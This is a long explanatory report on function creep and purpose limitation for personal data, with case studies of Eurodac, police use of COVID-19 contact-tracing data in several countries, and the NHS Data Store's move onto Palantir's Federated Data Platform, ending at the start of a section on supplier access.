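# Reuse of personal data collected in the COVID-19 emergency, and what it means for AI training data

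## Function creep and the rules meant to prevent it

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and companies collected large amounts of personal data to track and treat the disease. Health services gathered test results and medical records, phone apps logged who had been near whom, and restaurants and bars kept lists of visitors. Much of this happened under emergency rules, and the collectors often promised to use the data only against COVID-19. Some of the data was later used for police investigations, new public services, commercial products, research on other diseases, and training artificial intelligence (AI) models.

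This kind of spread is usually called function creep. The main legal defence against it is a rule called purpose limitation, and both predate the pandemic.

### What counts as function creep

Writers on surveillance and technology used the term "function creep" for years without defining it. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) wrote that hundreds of publications used the term each year, but nobody had yet written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...".

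A system's proper activity is what it is there to do, so a faster fingerprint scanner in the same asylum office is not function creep. The change has to be transformative, meaning a change in kind and not just in amount. It is also hard to perceive, because it looks like more of the same. Finally, it is contestable, meaning people could reasonably object to it if they recognised it as a change. Contestability separates function creep from innovation. In the longer abstract in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, Koops attributes the worry partly to the change itself and partly to the failure to acknowledge that it needs discussion.

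The spread of data to a new use is function creep if nobody openly decided on it in a way the people affected could contest. It is authorised repurposing if a published law, an official direction or a fresh request for consent openly changed the purpose. Documents can show which of the two happened. Either kind of reuse can be good or bad, since a legislature can openly authorise something harmful and a hospital can drift into a use that saves lives.

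Some critics think the term "function creep" is misleading because it treats reuse as an aberration. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, describes function creep as the normal way algorithmic systems operate, since the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. That seems right as a prediction, because anyone who builds a large database should expect requests to use it for something else. But the test of whether a new use was openly decided still applies, even when that use was entirely predictable.

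### Eurodac, an asylum database that opened to police

Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, is an awkward case for the distinction. The Council of the European Union created it through *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) to support the Dublin rules, which make one country responsible for each asylum claim. Officials send each applicant's fingerprints to the central system, and a match reveals an earlier application or border crossing elsewhere. Eurodac began work in January 2003. *Border Reconfiguration, Migration Governance, and Fundamental Rights* (Bredström, Krifors and Mešić, 2022), a review of the social science research on the database, reports that early assurances ruled out other uses, including criminal investigations of asylum seekers.

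According to the European Commission's own proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission suggested police access as early as 2005 and removed it from its draft law in 2010. It restored the provision in 2012, saying it was needed as part of a "balanced deal" in the wider negotiations on asylum law. The argument for access was that police investigating terrorism and serious crime need the fullest information available, and that a fingerprint from a crime scene may match no other record.

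Peter Hustinx, then the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's internal privacy regulator, objected in the EDPS's *EURODAC* (2012) that the Commission had offered no evidence that existing police channels fell short. He also pointed out that police access to Eurodac would be unfair, because a fingerprint left at a burglary could identify a burglar who had once sought asylum, but not one from a group whose prints nobody had stored.

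The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013) opened the Eurodac asylum fingerprint database to national police forces and to Europol, the EU's police agency. Searches became possible in July 2015, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Economic Migrants and Asylum Seekers in Ten Fingers* (2017). The regulation's preamble describes police access as "a change of the original purpose" that interferes with the right to private life. Police first had to search their own fingerprint databases and, in most cases, those of other member states. They also needed reasonable grounds to believe that a search would substantially help with a case of terrorism or serious crime. A separate verifying authority had to check each request, though in urgent cases it could do so after the search.

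The 2000 law allowed the processing of Eurodac data "only for the purposes set out in" an article of the Dublin Convention. The Commission's marked-up proposal, also on EU Monitor, keeps those words and inserts "this Regulation" after them. Because the regulation now included police searches, the limit allowed them too, though its wording had barely changed.

By the test above, this was authorised repurposing, because there was a published law, a public objection and years of argument beforehand. Bredström and colleagues nonetheless discuss it as function creep, and Privacy International's *The EURODAC debate* describes authorities as breaking promises they made when they collected the data. Calling it authorised leaves out a fair point from the critics. Asylum seekers have to give their fingerprints and have no vote in the countries that changed the rules. Eurodac kept an applicant's record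 for ten years, so someone fingerprinted in 2010 under the old promise could still be in the database when police searches began.

The practical effect of the change is hard to judge. Police forces and Europol ran 1,103 searches in 2025, less than 0.1% of the system's traffic, according to *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025* from eu-LISA, the agency that operates the database. This low number is equally consistent with the safeguards working and with Hustinx's doubt that police needed the access at all. It is also a poor measure of how many people the searches expose, because each one runs against the whole database, which held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints at the end of that year.

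Niovi Vavoula (2024), in *The Transformation of Eurodac from an Asylum Tool into an Immigration Database*, counts ten purposes in the replacement law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024), among them helping to return irregular migrants. Intelligence services, which the 2013 law had shut out, may now search the database, and police no longer have to try other fingerprint systems first. The conditions that made the first change defensible therefore lasted about eleven years. Vavoula also warns of "information creep": people already in the database may never have learned of the new uses. The new law became applicable on 12 June 2026 and lowered the age for fingerprinting from 14 to six. It also added a safeguard, a yearly independent inspection of police access in every member state, which Poland's data protection authority, UODO, describes in *The new Eurodac is coming into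 force* (2026).

### The rules, applied to one patient's record

The precise terms of data protection law are easiest to learn from an example. Anna Reid, an invented patient, is 61 and has a general practitioner (GP, a family doctor) in Leeds. Her GP record holds her name, address, date of birth and National Health Service (NHS) number. It also lists asthma since 1998, a course of antidepressants in 2014, and a positive COVID-19 test on 9 April 2020.

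The whole record is personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as any information relating to an identifiable person. The GDPR took effect in 2018, and the United Kingdom kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Reid's GP practice decides why and how it keeps the record, which makes it the controller, the body responsible for the data. A software firm that only stores the record on the practice's behalf is a processor. *The Seven Sins of Personal-Data Processing Systems Under GDPR* (Shastri, Wasserman and Chidambaram, 2019) makes the same distinction between Spotify, which decides what to do with its customers' listening histories, and the Google cloud service that processes them. If a national health body takes a copy of Reid's record for its own purposes, it becomes a controller too.

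Every controller needs a legal basis, a reason the law accepts for using the data. The best known of the six is consent, meaning the person's specific and freely given agreement. Others include a legal obligation and a task in the public interest. Health data needs a further justification, which medical care or the protection of public health can supply. Reid's GP practice does not need her consent in this legal sense to keep notes on her, and she has probably never given it. Consent was often never the basis for using data in public health care, although discussions of data reuse often assume that it was given first and later overridden.

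Purpose limitation is the rule that a controller collects personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and does not then use it in ways incompatible with them. It forbids only incompatible uses, so it is looser than the ban on any other use that Shastri and colleagues describe. Article 6(4) of the GDPR sets out a test for whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one, and the regulation also treats scientific research favourably. The rule still has force. In January 2019 the French regulator fined Google €50 million, in part because the consent it obtained for personalised advertising was not specific enough to cover some 20 services.

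Suppose an analyst replaces Reid's name and NHS number with the code 7Q41 and removes her street address. The record is now de-identified, or "pseudonymised" in the GDPR's terms. Anyone with the key can still link 7Q41 to Anna Reid. A neighbour might identify her without it, since few 61-year-old women in one part of Leeds have her combination of asthma, antidepressants and a positive test on that date. The record therefore remains personal data, at least for anyone with a reasonable means of tracing it to her, and purpose limitation still applies.

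If the analyst publishes only a count, say that 214 patients in their sixties in Leeds tested positive that month, nobody can reasonably identify Reid from it. The count is anonymous data, so data protection law does not apply and a controller can reuse it without satisfying any purpose rule. For detailed records, the claim that data is anonymous is often too optimistic. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) judge perfect anonymisation frequently infeasible, and cite the case of an AOL user whom reporters identified from search logs that carried a number in place of her name.

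Purpose limitation has serious opponents. Biega and Finck quote scholars who hold that large-scale data yields its value only through repeated reuse, and others who expect the principle to be abandoned. Biega and Finck accept that reuse can do good, such as when recordings from voice-operated devices help to predict illness. Researchers could also use records like Reid's to study how asthma patients fared after infection, at little extra cost and without losing the people who never answer letters asking for consent. Biega and Finck reply that many systems could do as well with much less data, and that the rule maintains a balance of power between people and the bodies that hold their data. This only partly answers the objection, because it bears more directly on how much data a system needs than on whether anyone may reuse it.

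### What an emergency loosens

Police first searched Eurodac ten years after the Commission suggested giving them access. In an emergency, the same limits on reuse can be loosened within weeks, usually for reasons that are good at the time.

A research team that wanted identifiable records like Reid's would normally need her agreement, or special approval to go without it, and her practice could decline to take part. In an epidemic, a health minister can order every practice to hand over records, so a legal duty replaces consent. That removes Reid's choice and also her doctor's, and the doctor's refusal was often the bigger obstacle in practice.

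The range of data collected also widens in an emergency. In the spring of 2020 it was unclear which conditions made the disease dangerous, so it made sense to record Reid's asthma, her prescriptions and much else alongside her test result. That breadth also makes the dataset attractive for almost any other medical question.

In a pandemic, nearly every request to reuse data is urgent, so approval gets faster or passes to more junior officials. A single official signs off in a day on a request that a committee would have spent months considering, with review afterwards if there is time. The 2013 Eurodac law allowed a limited form of this for urgent searches.

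Finally, governments extend the end dates. Emergency powers tend to have an expiry date, but the disease continues past it, and by then hospitals and researchers depend on the data. Each extension of six months or a year seems minor compared with the disruption of switching the system off. Of the four changes, this one comes closest to what Koops means by "imperceptible".

None of these steps is function creep as long as the data is used only to fight the disease. But together they produce a broad, compulsory collection of data, with little review and no firm end date, and its holders will soon receive proposals to use it for other purposes.

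### Why training an AI model is a new use

An AI model is a program that derives its behaviour from examples, called its training set, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Its weights, often many millions of numbers, determine its output for any input, and training adjusts them. For example, a developer might give a model the first part of Reid's history, asthma and then antidepressants, and have it predict the next entry. Software compares the prediction with the real entry, the positive test, and shifts the weights slightly so that the next prediction will be closer. After this process is repeated on millions of patients' records, the weights capture patterns in how illnesses follow one another. They contain no file on Anna Reid that someone could open, but details of individual records can sometimes be recovered from them, an effect called memorisation.

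Training a model on Reid's record differs from looking it up to treat her or counting her among the infected. The trained model makes predictions about other people, and it keeps working after the controller has deleted the records it learned from. Withdrawing one person's data from the model is difficult, and Biega and Finck list the lack of a practical way to do so without considerable expense among the main obstacles to applying the law. The model may also be used for tasks that nobody had in mind when the data was collected. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide the life of information into seven states, from "collected" through "inferred" to "acted upon", and argue that each raises new questions about the information's legal basis and its provenance, or documented origin.

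A new use of data may still serve the original purpose, however. A model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will need intensive care arguably serves the purpose for which a health service collected Reid's test result. If the same model is later used to predict heart attacks, that argument is much harder to make. Whether the purpose is new depends on what the model is for, which developers of general-purpose models often cannot say in advance.

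The pandemic is a useful test of these rules because governments and companies in many countries made many promises of limited use in the same short period, 2020 and 2021, and for the same reason. The people they made them to often had little chance to refuse. Some promises had the force of statute, while others rested on a privacy notice or a minister's word. More than five years later, each promise can be compared with what happened to the data. However, undisclosed reuse leaves little trace, so it is easier to show that a promise was broken than that it was kept.

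## Police and intelligence use of contact tracing data

Contact tracing means finding people who have been near an infected person so that they can isolate before infecting others. In 2020 many governments added phone apps to health workers' usual interviews. Proximity apps use Bluetooth to record which other phones have come close, while attendance apps record where users have been, usually by having them scan a QR code at the door. Either record can help police find out who was with a murder victim or who was in a bar when a fight began.

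Ministers in Singapore and Western Australia said that only contact tracers would use these records. Police in both places lawfully requested them within about two months of launch.

### Singapore's TraceTogether

Singapore released the TraceTogether app on 20 March 2020 and later added a small token that people could carry instead. The Singapore news site Mothership (2021) reported from Parliament that the device recorded close contacts but not locations, and that it wiped its encrypted log after 25 days. If a user tested positive, the government sent a PIN, and the log left the device only after the user entered the PIN.

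On 8 June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the Singapore government's digital programme, said TraceTogether data was "purely for contact tracing, period". *Police Asked For TraceTogether Data To Solve Punggol Field Murder* (MustShareNews, 2021) points out that police had already requested some of it to investigate the killing of Tay Rui Hao, 38, who was stabbed while jogging on 10 May. Detectives used section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets police seek any information a person holds unless another law excludes it. They gained nothing from the data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, told Parliament that the suspect had not installed the app (*COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, 2021). According to Mothership (2021), The Straits Times believed the data came from the victim's phone.

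Mothership (2021) reported the timeline that Balakrishnan gave Parliament. In late October 2020 a member of the public asked him whether he was certain that police would not use the data in murder cases. His staff checked and told him that the Criminal Procedure Code applied and that police had already made one request. Ministers then discussed whether to exempt the data. In early December Christopher de Souza, an MP from the governing party, submitted a question on the subject. On 4 January 2021, about two months after Balakrishnan had learned of it, Tan's *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) confirmed that police could obtain "any data, including TraceTogether (TT) data". By then 78% of the population had joined TraceTogether.

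Balakrishnan said he had not thought of the Code when he made his promise. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim (2021) replied that several ministers had given the same blanket assurance since at least mid-2020. Balakrishnan's account explains the June statement well enough, but not the silence after October.

On 8 January the government admitted its error and promised a law in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement from what is now the digital ministry, MDDI. It introduced the bill on 1 February as urgent business, and Parliament passed it the next day. Under Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), public bodies could use personal contact tracing data only for contact tracing, except that police could use it to investigate seven categories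 of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. The limit applied "despite any other written law", so section 20 no longer applied to the data in lesser cases. An officer who misused the data risked two years in prison and a fine of S$20,000. Tan added that only officers of inspector rank or above could request the data, and that the Criminal Investigation Department had to approve each request.

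The law limited the police power, which had covered any offence, to a short list of offences. It also openly ended the promise that people had relied on when they joined, including for data they had already handed over. In February 2021, police access changed from function creep to authorised repurposing. Until then, the general power was public, but nobody had openly decided to apply it to TraceTogether, and a minister had denied that it would apply.

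The limit also covered only data that identifies someone, and the bill classed "de-identified data" as anonymised. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) confirmed that de-identified records remained available for epidemiological research. In Singapore, unlike under the GDPR, removing the name was enough to exempt a record from the law's limits.

Singapore shut down its contact tracing system after 5 January 2024. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the government deleted the data except for data from the Punggol Field case, which police are keeping indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

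### Western Australia's SafeWA

Western Australia launched SafeWA, an attendance app, on 25 November 2020. The state premier, Mark McGowan, posted on Facebook that only authorised contact tracing staff would have access to the data, and the official press release ruled out "any other purpose". *When Trust Fails Purpose* (Morris and Bunn, 2023) reports that from 5 December people had to register, by app or on paper, to enter many venues. People who refused faced up to 12 months in prison or a fine of A$50,000, though police had issued no fines by mid-2021. By then, more than 1.9 million people had registered, in a state of under 2.7 million.

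On 12 December a gunman killed Nick Martin, a former leader of the Rebels motorcycle gang, at a Perth speedway. Two days later police obtained an order to produce a business record, which a justice of the peace can issue under the state's Criminal Investigation Act. On 23 December they received data on 1,639 check-ins at the speedway. The Star's *Police in Australia co-opted Covid-19 apps to fight crime* (2022) puts the figure at 2,439 race-goers. Morris and Bunn report that all the police disclosures together covered more than 2,400 people, so The Star's figure may be the total for all disclosures rather than the count for this murder.

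Western Australian police made seven applications for SafeWA data by the end of May 2021, six by order and one by request. The government announced two uses, but the state's Auditor General counted three disclosures, from applications dated 14 December, 24 December and 10 March, according to ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*. The orders covered the murder, a stabbing, a possible quarantine breach and an assault that left someone with a cut lip. The assault is hard to reconcile with the official account of "two serious crimes".

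Health officials knew about the access from the beginning because they handled the orders. The Auditor General asked about SafeWA's data protection on 28 January 2021, and the health department asked her to delay the audit. The department told her about the police access in March, during the audit. On 12 March its director general also wrote to the police commissioner, warning that access could damage public confidence. McGowan learned of the access in April and asked police to stop. iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data* reports that the commissioner, Chris Dawson, told him officers could lawfully access any information unless a law expressly forbade it. As State Emergency Coordinator, Dawson had also signed the order that made check-ins compulsory. Police applied for the data three more times in April and May but did not get it.

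The public found out on 15 June, when the attorney general, John Quigley, introduced a bill to stop the practice and cited the police access as an example of why it was needed. Six months had passed since the first order and about two since the premier found out. The Conversation suggested that the government may have held back until it had a remedy to announce. McGowan said drafting the law had taken that long. Both explanations could be true. In the meantime, people went on checking in under a promise that the government knew police were not keeping.

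The Parliament of Western Australia's *Protection of Information* (2021) passed on 17 June and took full effect on 22 June. It restricts check-in data to contact tracing and closely related purposes, overrides the Criminal Investigation Act, and makes the data inadmissible in almost any court case. Misuse can bring three years in prison. Unlike Singapore's law, it makes no exception for murder, and it exempts only statistics that could not reasonably identify anyone, so coded individual records stay protected. Police could still use data they had already obtained by order. The definition of protected data does not obviously include data from the state's travel pass system, which police ran and used in more than a dozen criminal investigations.

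It is unknown whether the data helped to solve Martin's murder. The killer pleaded guilty in September 2021, so no court examined the evidence, and The Star reports that police already had a large amount of it. Emergency law barred prosecutors from using a person's compulsory check-in against that person, so the data was mainly useful for finding witnesses.

### A promise against a general power

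Singapore and Western Australia made the same mistake. In each case, a minister or a press release stated what the data was for, but that statement did not legally bind the police. A general power passed years earlier let the police demand information from anyone. It covered every new database unless a statute made an exception, and no statute exempted contact tracing data. The health department had to comply with an order to produce the data, because refusing without a reasonable excuse was an offence in Western Australia. Keeping the promise required legislation that overrode the police power. Both parliaments eventually passed it within days of introducing a bill, which supports Morris and Bunn's point that the protection could have been there from the start.

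SafeWA's privacy policy allowed disclosure where the law required it, and Dawson cited the terms he had accepted when he signed up. Someone who read the terms could have predicted what police did, but the premier's Facebook post indicated the opposite. Queensland police used a similar general power. Denham Sadler reports in *Qld police accessed QR code check-in app data* that they obtained a warrant for check-in data after a police gun and taser went missing in a pub. Officers found the gun by searching the premises more thoroughly.

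In Taiwan, people checked in by sending a free text message to 1922, and the government said the texts were for tracing infections only. In June 2021 a judge in Taichung disclosed that police had relied on such messages when they applied for a search warrant. The police were already wiretapping the suspect's phone, so they received the check-in texts along with the suspect's other messages, without asking the health authorities. Officials then said that investigators should not use the check-in texts.

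German law forbade police from using contact tracing data. The Luca app, which many restaurants used to register guests, encrypted each check-in so that only the venue and the local health office together could unlock it. In November 2021 a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz. Police wanted to find witnesses, so the health office obtained the guest data as if there had been an infection, and investigators received the details of 21 people. The encryption did not prevent this because it relied on the health office requesting data only to trace infections. After the broadcaster SWR reported the case in January 2022, prosecutors admitted that they had lacked a sufficient legal basis and apologised.

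In April 2020, emergency rules in the Canadian province of Ontario let police and other first responders look up who had tested positive, so that officers could protect themselves on calls. Police ran more than 95,000 searches before the province ended access that summer, after civil liberties and legal aid groups went to court. The groups said some searches covered whole areas rather than an address officers were about to visit.

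Israel instead used security data for public health. In March 2020 its government ordered the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to trace infections with a phone-location system built for counterterrorism. The Supreme Court ruled in April that this needed a statute, which parliament passed in July. In March 2021 the court limited the tracking to patients who would not cooperate with health investigators. By then the new use had been authorised through open debate in the courts and parliament. The government still revived wider tracking for a few days when the Omicron variant appeared.

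China's health codes turned a person's phone screen green or red according to infection risk, and people with a red code could not board trains or enter public buildings. In June 2022, people who had lost access to deposits in several rural banks found their codes turning red as they travelled to the Chinese city of Zhengzhou to protest. The city had no legal argument for the red codes, and its own discipline inspectors found that officials had given them to 1,317 depositors. Five officials were punished. Officials had used the system to control people's movements as well as to collect information about them.

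| Case | Stated purpose | Power used | Known use | How it came out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, TraceTogether | Contact tracing only | Criminal Procedure Code | One request, nothing useful | MP's question, January 2021 | Law limiting police to seven categories of crime |
| Western Australia, SafeWA | Contact tracing only | Order to produce a business record | Seven applications, three disclosures | Audit, then a speech introducing the bill, June 2021 | Law barring police use |
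| Queensland, Check In Qld | Contact tracing | Search warrant | One warrant | Press reports, June 2021 | Police policy against warrants except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Taiwan, 1922 texts | Contact tracing only | Wiretap | At least one investigation | Judge's disclosure, June 2021 | Officials told investigators not to use the texts |
| Mainz, Luca | Contact tracing only | None; the law forbade it | 21 people's details | Broadcaster, January 2022 | Apology and a regulator's inquiry |
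| Ontario, test database | Protecting first responders | Emergency order | Over 95,000 searches | Legal challenge, 2020 | Access ended |
| Israel, Shin Bet | Counterterrorism | Emergency rules, then statute | Nationwide tracking | Government announcement | Court limits |
| Zhengzhou, health codes | Infection risk | None | 1,317 depositors | Depositors' complaints, June 2022 | Five officials punished |

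The table lists only cases that someone discovered, so it cannot show how common police access was. Several were discovered partly by luck, through a backbencher's question, a judge's willingness to write about a warrant, or an auditor's choice of app. Nobody has published a count of police requests across the countries that ran such systems. Even the holders of the data may not know how often police obtained it. The Auditor General found that Western Australia's health department did not check its access logs for improper use. Dawson defended his force by saying that it had obtained information twice out of 249 million transactions, but that compares the number of police orders with the number of check-ins, and one order alone obtained 1,639 check-ins.

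### Where the limits held

Australia's federal government handled its app, COVIDSafe, differently from the states. The app, launched in late April 2020, recorded which users had been near each other, but not their location. From the start, an order under the Biosecurity Act limited use of the data to contact tracing and overrode every other Australian law. Parliament replaced the order with a statute, effective 16 May, that kept the override and made other uses a crime. Morris and Bunn treat this statute as the model that Western Australia should have copied seven months later. In November 2020 Australia's intelligence watchdog reported that agencies had incidentally collected some of the data along with other material, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it.

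COVIDSafe is a weak test of the statute because police had little reason to want its data. The Conversation described the app in 2021 as "little more than the butt of jokes", and Australians had mostly turned to QR code attendance apps, which held names, places and times for most of the population.

The Australian Capital Territory, which includes Canberra, introduced its bill before the police or anyone else had tried to obtain the data, according to an official explanation by the ACT Parliamentary Counsel (2021). The explanation also noted that the territory's human rights commissioner had recommended removing the courts' power to compel disclosure.

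Other places relied on the app's design to protect the data. In a centralised design, check-ins or contact logs go to a government server, where they can be linked to names. In an on-phone design, such as the one Apple and Google offered to health authorities in 2020, each phone broadcasts random codes that keep changing and stores the codes it receives. When someone tests positive, their phone uploads only the codes it has sent. Other phones download these codes and check them against the ones they have stored. The server has no record of who met whom, so an order to the health department would produce nothing useful. The Associated Press reports that QR check-in systems in New Zealand and the United Kingdom similarly did not keep people's movements in a central database.

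The privacy of a contact tracing log depends on more than where it is stored. TraceTogether also kept its log on the phone, but the government could convert the codes back into phone numbers, so a log taken from one handset could identify the people its owner had met. Under an on-phone design, police can still seize a single phone and may find a list of venues on it, but they cannot query a server for everyone who was at a particular venue, such as a speedway.

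Victoria Police asked for check-in data three times in December 2020, and the health department and the agency running the app refused, according to InnovationAus' *Victoria won’t prevent police accessing QR code check-in data*. Documents in iTnews' *AFP, Vic Police and Illion requested Victorian QR code data* show that the Australian Federal Police and Illion, a credit checking company, also asked and were refused. ABC's *Details of previously secret battle over Victorian COVID contact tracing information* reports that the department went to court to keep tracing data from the state's workplace safety regulator, which was investigating the department. The department also had its own conduct to protect, so that case looks less like a pure defence of privacy.

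The Mandarin's *Who’s been looking at your check-in data?* reports that, despite these refusals, the health department and the app's operator had indicated they would obey a court warrant. A minister defended the police's right to seek one. Victoria did not rule out police access by warrant until its pandemic bill later in 2021, which Sadler describes in *Victoria moves to block police from COVID check-in data*.

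### The case for police access, and what it cost

Police and ministers argued that health data should not be exempt from police access when lives are at stake. Balakrishnan pointed out that police can obtain phone and banking records even though these are also private by law. He asked MPs whether any of them would refuse the parents of a kidnapped child who begged police to unlock the child's token. Tan described a terrorist attack in which contact records could reveal accomplices before they struck again. Shanmugam, the law minister, asked how a murder victim's family would feel if police chose not to look at the data. Bateman's Bay Post's *Top WA cop defends accessing tracing data* reports that Dawson told a radio station, "Don't expect me to do my job half-baked." He also said he had refused one application, which concerned drugs in a quarantine hotel. McGowan, who was legislating to stop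 that access, conceded that many people would find it reasonable.

The kidnapping example is hard to answer, but such examples are hypothetical, and the known cases are weaker evidence. Singapore's single request yielded nothing useful, and in Queensland a search of the premises found the gun. Unlike bank records, the Western Australian data was collected for a health purpose from people who had to hand over their whereabouts under threat of prison. A state that can turn such a duty into a source of evidence has gained a power that its parliament never debated. Exceptions for serious crime also may not stay narrow. During the Singapore debate, several MPs asked for more offences on the list, including molestation, and Tan agreed that the data would help there but declined to add it.

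The strongest practical objection to police use of the data is that people who fear the police will stop checking in, and the disease will spread. InnovationAus' *States urged to protect QR code check-in data* reports that legal and civil liberties groups gave state governments this warning. There is little evidence for this effect. Balakrishnan said that in Singapore, 350 people asked the government to delete their data in the month after the disclosure, while 390,000 joined. The share of the population with the app or token rose from 78% to more than 80%. The Mandarin reports that use of SafeWA in Western Australia was unaffected in the week after the news.

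None of these figures comes from a study comparing people who heard the news with people who did not. Joining was also barely voluntary, since Western Australia required registration by law and Singapore had announced that it would make TraceTogether a condition of entry to many venues. Singaporean MPs pointed out that someone could download the app and leave it disabled, so a count of users may not show how many people stopped cooperating. The Western Australian comparison covers a single week in which the government was also rushing through a ban, so it cannot separate the response to the news from the response to the ban. Fortune (2021) reported that public support in Singapore "took a hit", which could be true even as enrolment rose.

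Singapore's enrolment kept rising after people learned of the exception, which counts against the prediction of a sudden collapse. Balakrishnan said that Parliament would not have needed its debate had he added the words "subject to prevailing legislation" to his promise in June 2020. The continued rise is some evidence that an honest promise would have been enough to get people to enrol, at least where they needed the app to enter venues.

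## Emergency platforms and commercial services turned to other uses

Police who wanted contact tracing data had to get it from others, but some organisations already held pandemic data, or ran the systems that processed it, and found new uses for it themselves. Some governments kept emergency systems running for new purposes. Some companies took details that customers had given to enter a pub, board a plane or attend an online lesson, and used them for their own business.

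### From the COVID-19 Data Store to the Federated Data Platform

On 28 March 2020 the British government announced the NHS COVID-19 Data Store in a blog post, *The power of data in a pandemic* (2020). Officials deciding where to send ventilators were working from many organisations' spreadsheets, and the store would give them one live view of the data. Microsoft hosted it. Palantir, a US data analytics company best known for its work with intelligence and defence agencies, supplied Foundry, the software that cleaned and combined the data. The government promised to use the data only for COVID-19, and to destroy or return it and close the store when the emergency ended.

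According to NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store*, the store took in laboratory test results, hospital admissions and intensive care records. Staff replaced names with codes before loading the records, and Palantir and the project's consultancies, including McKinsey and Deloitte, could see only coded or aggregated data. openDemocracy's *Revealed* counted more than 300 official purposes for processing data in the store. A single purpose may be as narrow as one dashboard, so the count shows how broad the store was, but not necessarily that anyone used the data for purposes unrelated to COVID-19.

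Palantir was courting the NHS before the pandemic. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Data giant given ‘emergency’ Covid contract had been wooing NHS for months* (2021) describes a demonstration of Palantir's software to the chair of NHS England in San Francisco on 14 January 2020. Two months later the company had an emergency Covid contract for £1.

| Date | What the contract covered | Value |
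|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Foundry for the Data Store | £1 |
| July 2020 | Continued service | About £1 million |
| December 2020 | Two more years | £23 million |
| Early 2023 | Extension to 11 June 2023 | £11.5 million |
| June 2023 | Twelve months' transition to a new platform | £24.9 million |
| November 2023 | Federated Data Platform, up to seven years | £330 million |

The 2020 figures come from Digital Health, a trade news site, and the information about the extension comes from Foxglove's *The NHS’s multi-million pound deal with Palantir*. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site, lists the transition contract.

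The news site openDemocracy sued over the £23 million deal in February 2021. The next month the government committed not to extend Palantir's contract beyond COVID-19 without consulting the public, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *openDemocracy sues UK govt. over secretive £23m NHS data deal with Palantir*. By June 2023 the work already extended beyond COVID-19. The notice for the transition contract covers products built in response to the pandemic "for Covid-19 and elective recovery purposes", and elective recovery means clearing the backlog of planned operations. NHS England's *Federated Data Platform (FDP) Key messages and FAQ* (2023) gives "the coming months" as the time for a national discussion of health data and that October as the target for awarding the main contract, which left little room for the public to change the decision.

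The government launched an open competition for the main contract in January 2023. A minister said in an answer on Parallel Parliament that it had not considered other suppliers for the extension that kept Palantir in place until then, because keeping the incumbent would support the competition. HSJ, a health management journal, reported that NHS figures and rival firms accused NHS England of giving Palantir an unfair advantage with the transition deal. NHS England replied that it had used an official government framework.

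A group led by Palantir won the contract for the Federated Data Platform (FDP), which runs on Foundry. Each NHS trust (a body that runs hospitals) and each integrated care board (a body that plans regional services) has a separate version, and NHS England runs a national one.

### Which records moved

A new platform can use the same supplier and software as an older one without receiving its records. Suppose Anna Reid, the invented patient from Leeds, needs a hip operation in 2026. Her hospital may schedule it with an FDP tool, which reads the hospital's own waiting list and does not need her 2020 test result. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform national product privacy notices and DPIAs* lists 15 national products. Three have COVID in their names, and the others cover areas such as ambulances, flu vaccination and antibiotic resistance.

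Some COVID-19 data moved to the Federated Data Platform (FDP), the successor to the COVID-19 Data Store. NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2024) for the long COVID dashboard states that coded records from long COVID clinics go "into the COVID-19 Data Store in FDP". Data protection law requires a controller to write such an assessment before high-risk processing. Four years after the government promised to close the store, a store of that name was operating inside the new platform. The legal basis was still a COVID-19 Direction from 2020, patients could not opt out, and NHS England would keep the data for as long as the dashboard needed it.

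The COVID vaccination dashboard also replaced an earlier Foundry version. NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) shows that coded vaccination, staff and health-risk records enter the FDP through another NHS platform. These records include ethnicity data from GDPPR, the GP records that NHS England has collected since 2020 for COVID-19 purposes. NHS England said in its 2023 briefing that GP data would not be part of the national platform. In November 2024, NHS England also gave the national booking service access to the dashboard to help meet demand for flu jabs.

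Most of this is COVID-19 data still supporting COVID-19 services, but on a new system. Duncan McCann of the Good Law Project, a campaign group, argues in *Streeting has betrayed us on health records* that the promised deletion never happened. The 2024 assessment supports McCann on the closure of the store, but it does not show which of the 2020 records survive. NHS England says that the emergency notices requiring organisations to share confidential data expired on 30 June 2022, and that it went on receiving the data under a power that allows organisations to share it but does not require them to.

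A public tender and a published contract gave the platform its new purpose, so that change was authorised repurposing. The Data Store's continued operation looks more like function creep, because it stayed open through a series of extensions and technical documents, with no announcement that the promise no longer held.

### Supplier access that the paperwork left out

In the 2023 briefing, NHS England also wrote that the company behind the software could not access patient data. Elsewhere in the briefing it made a weaker promise, that the company would have no access except as the NHS directed.

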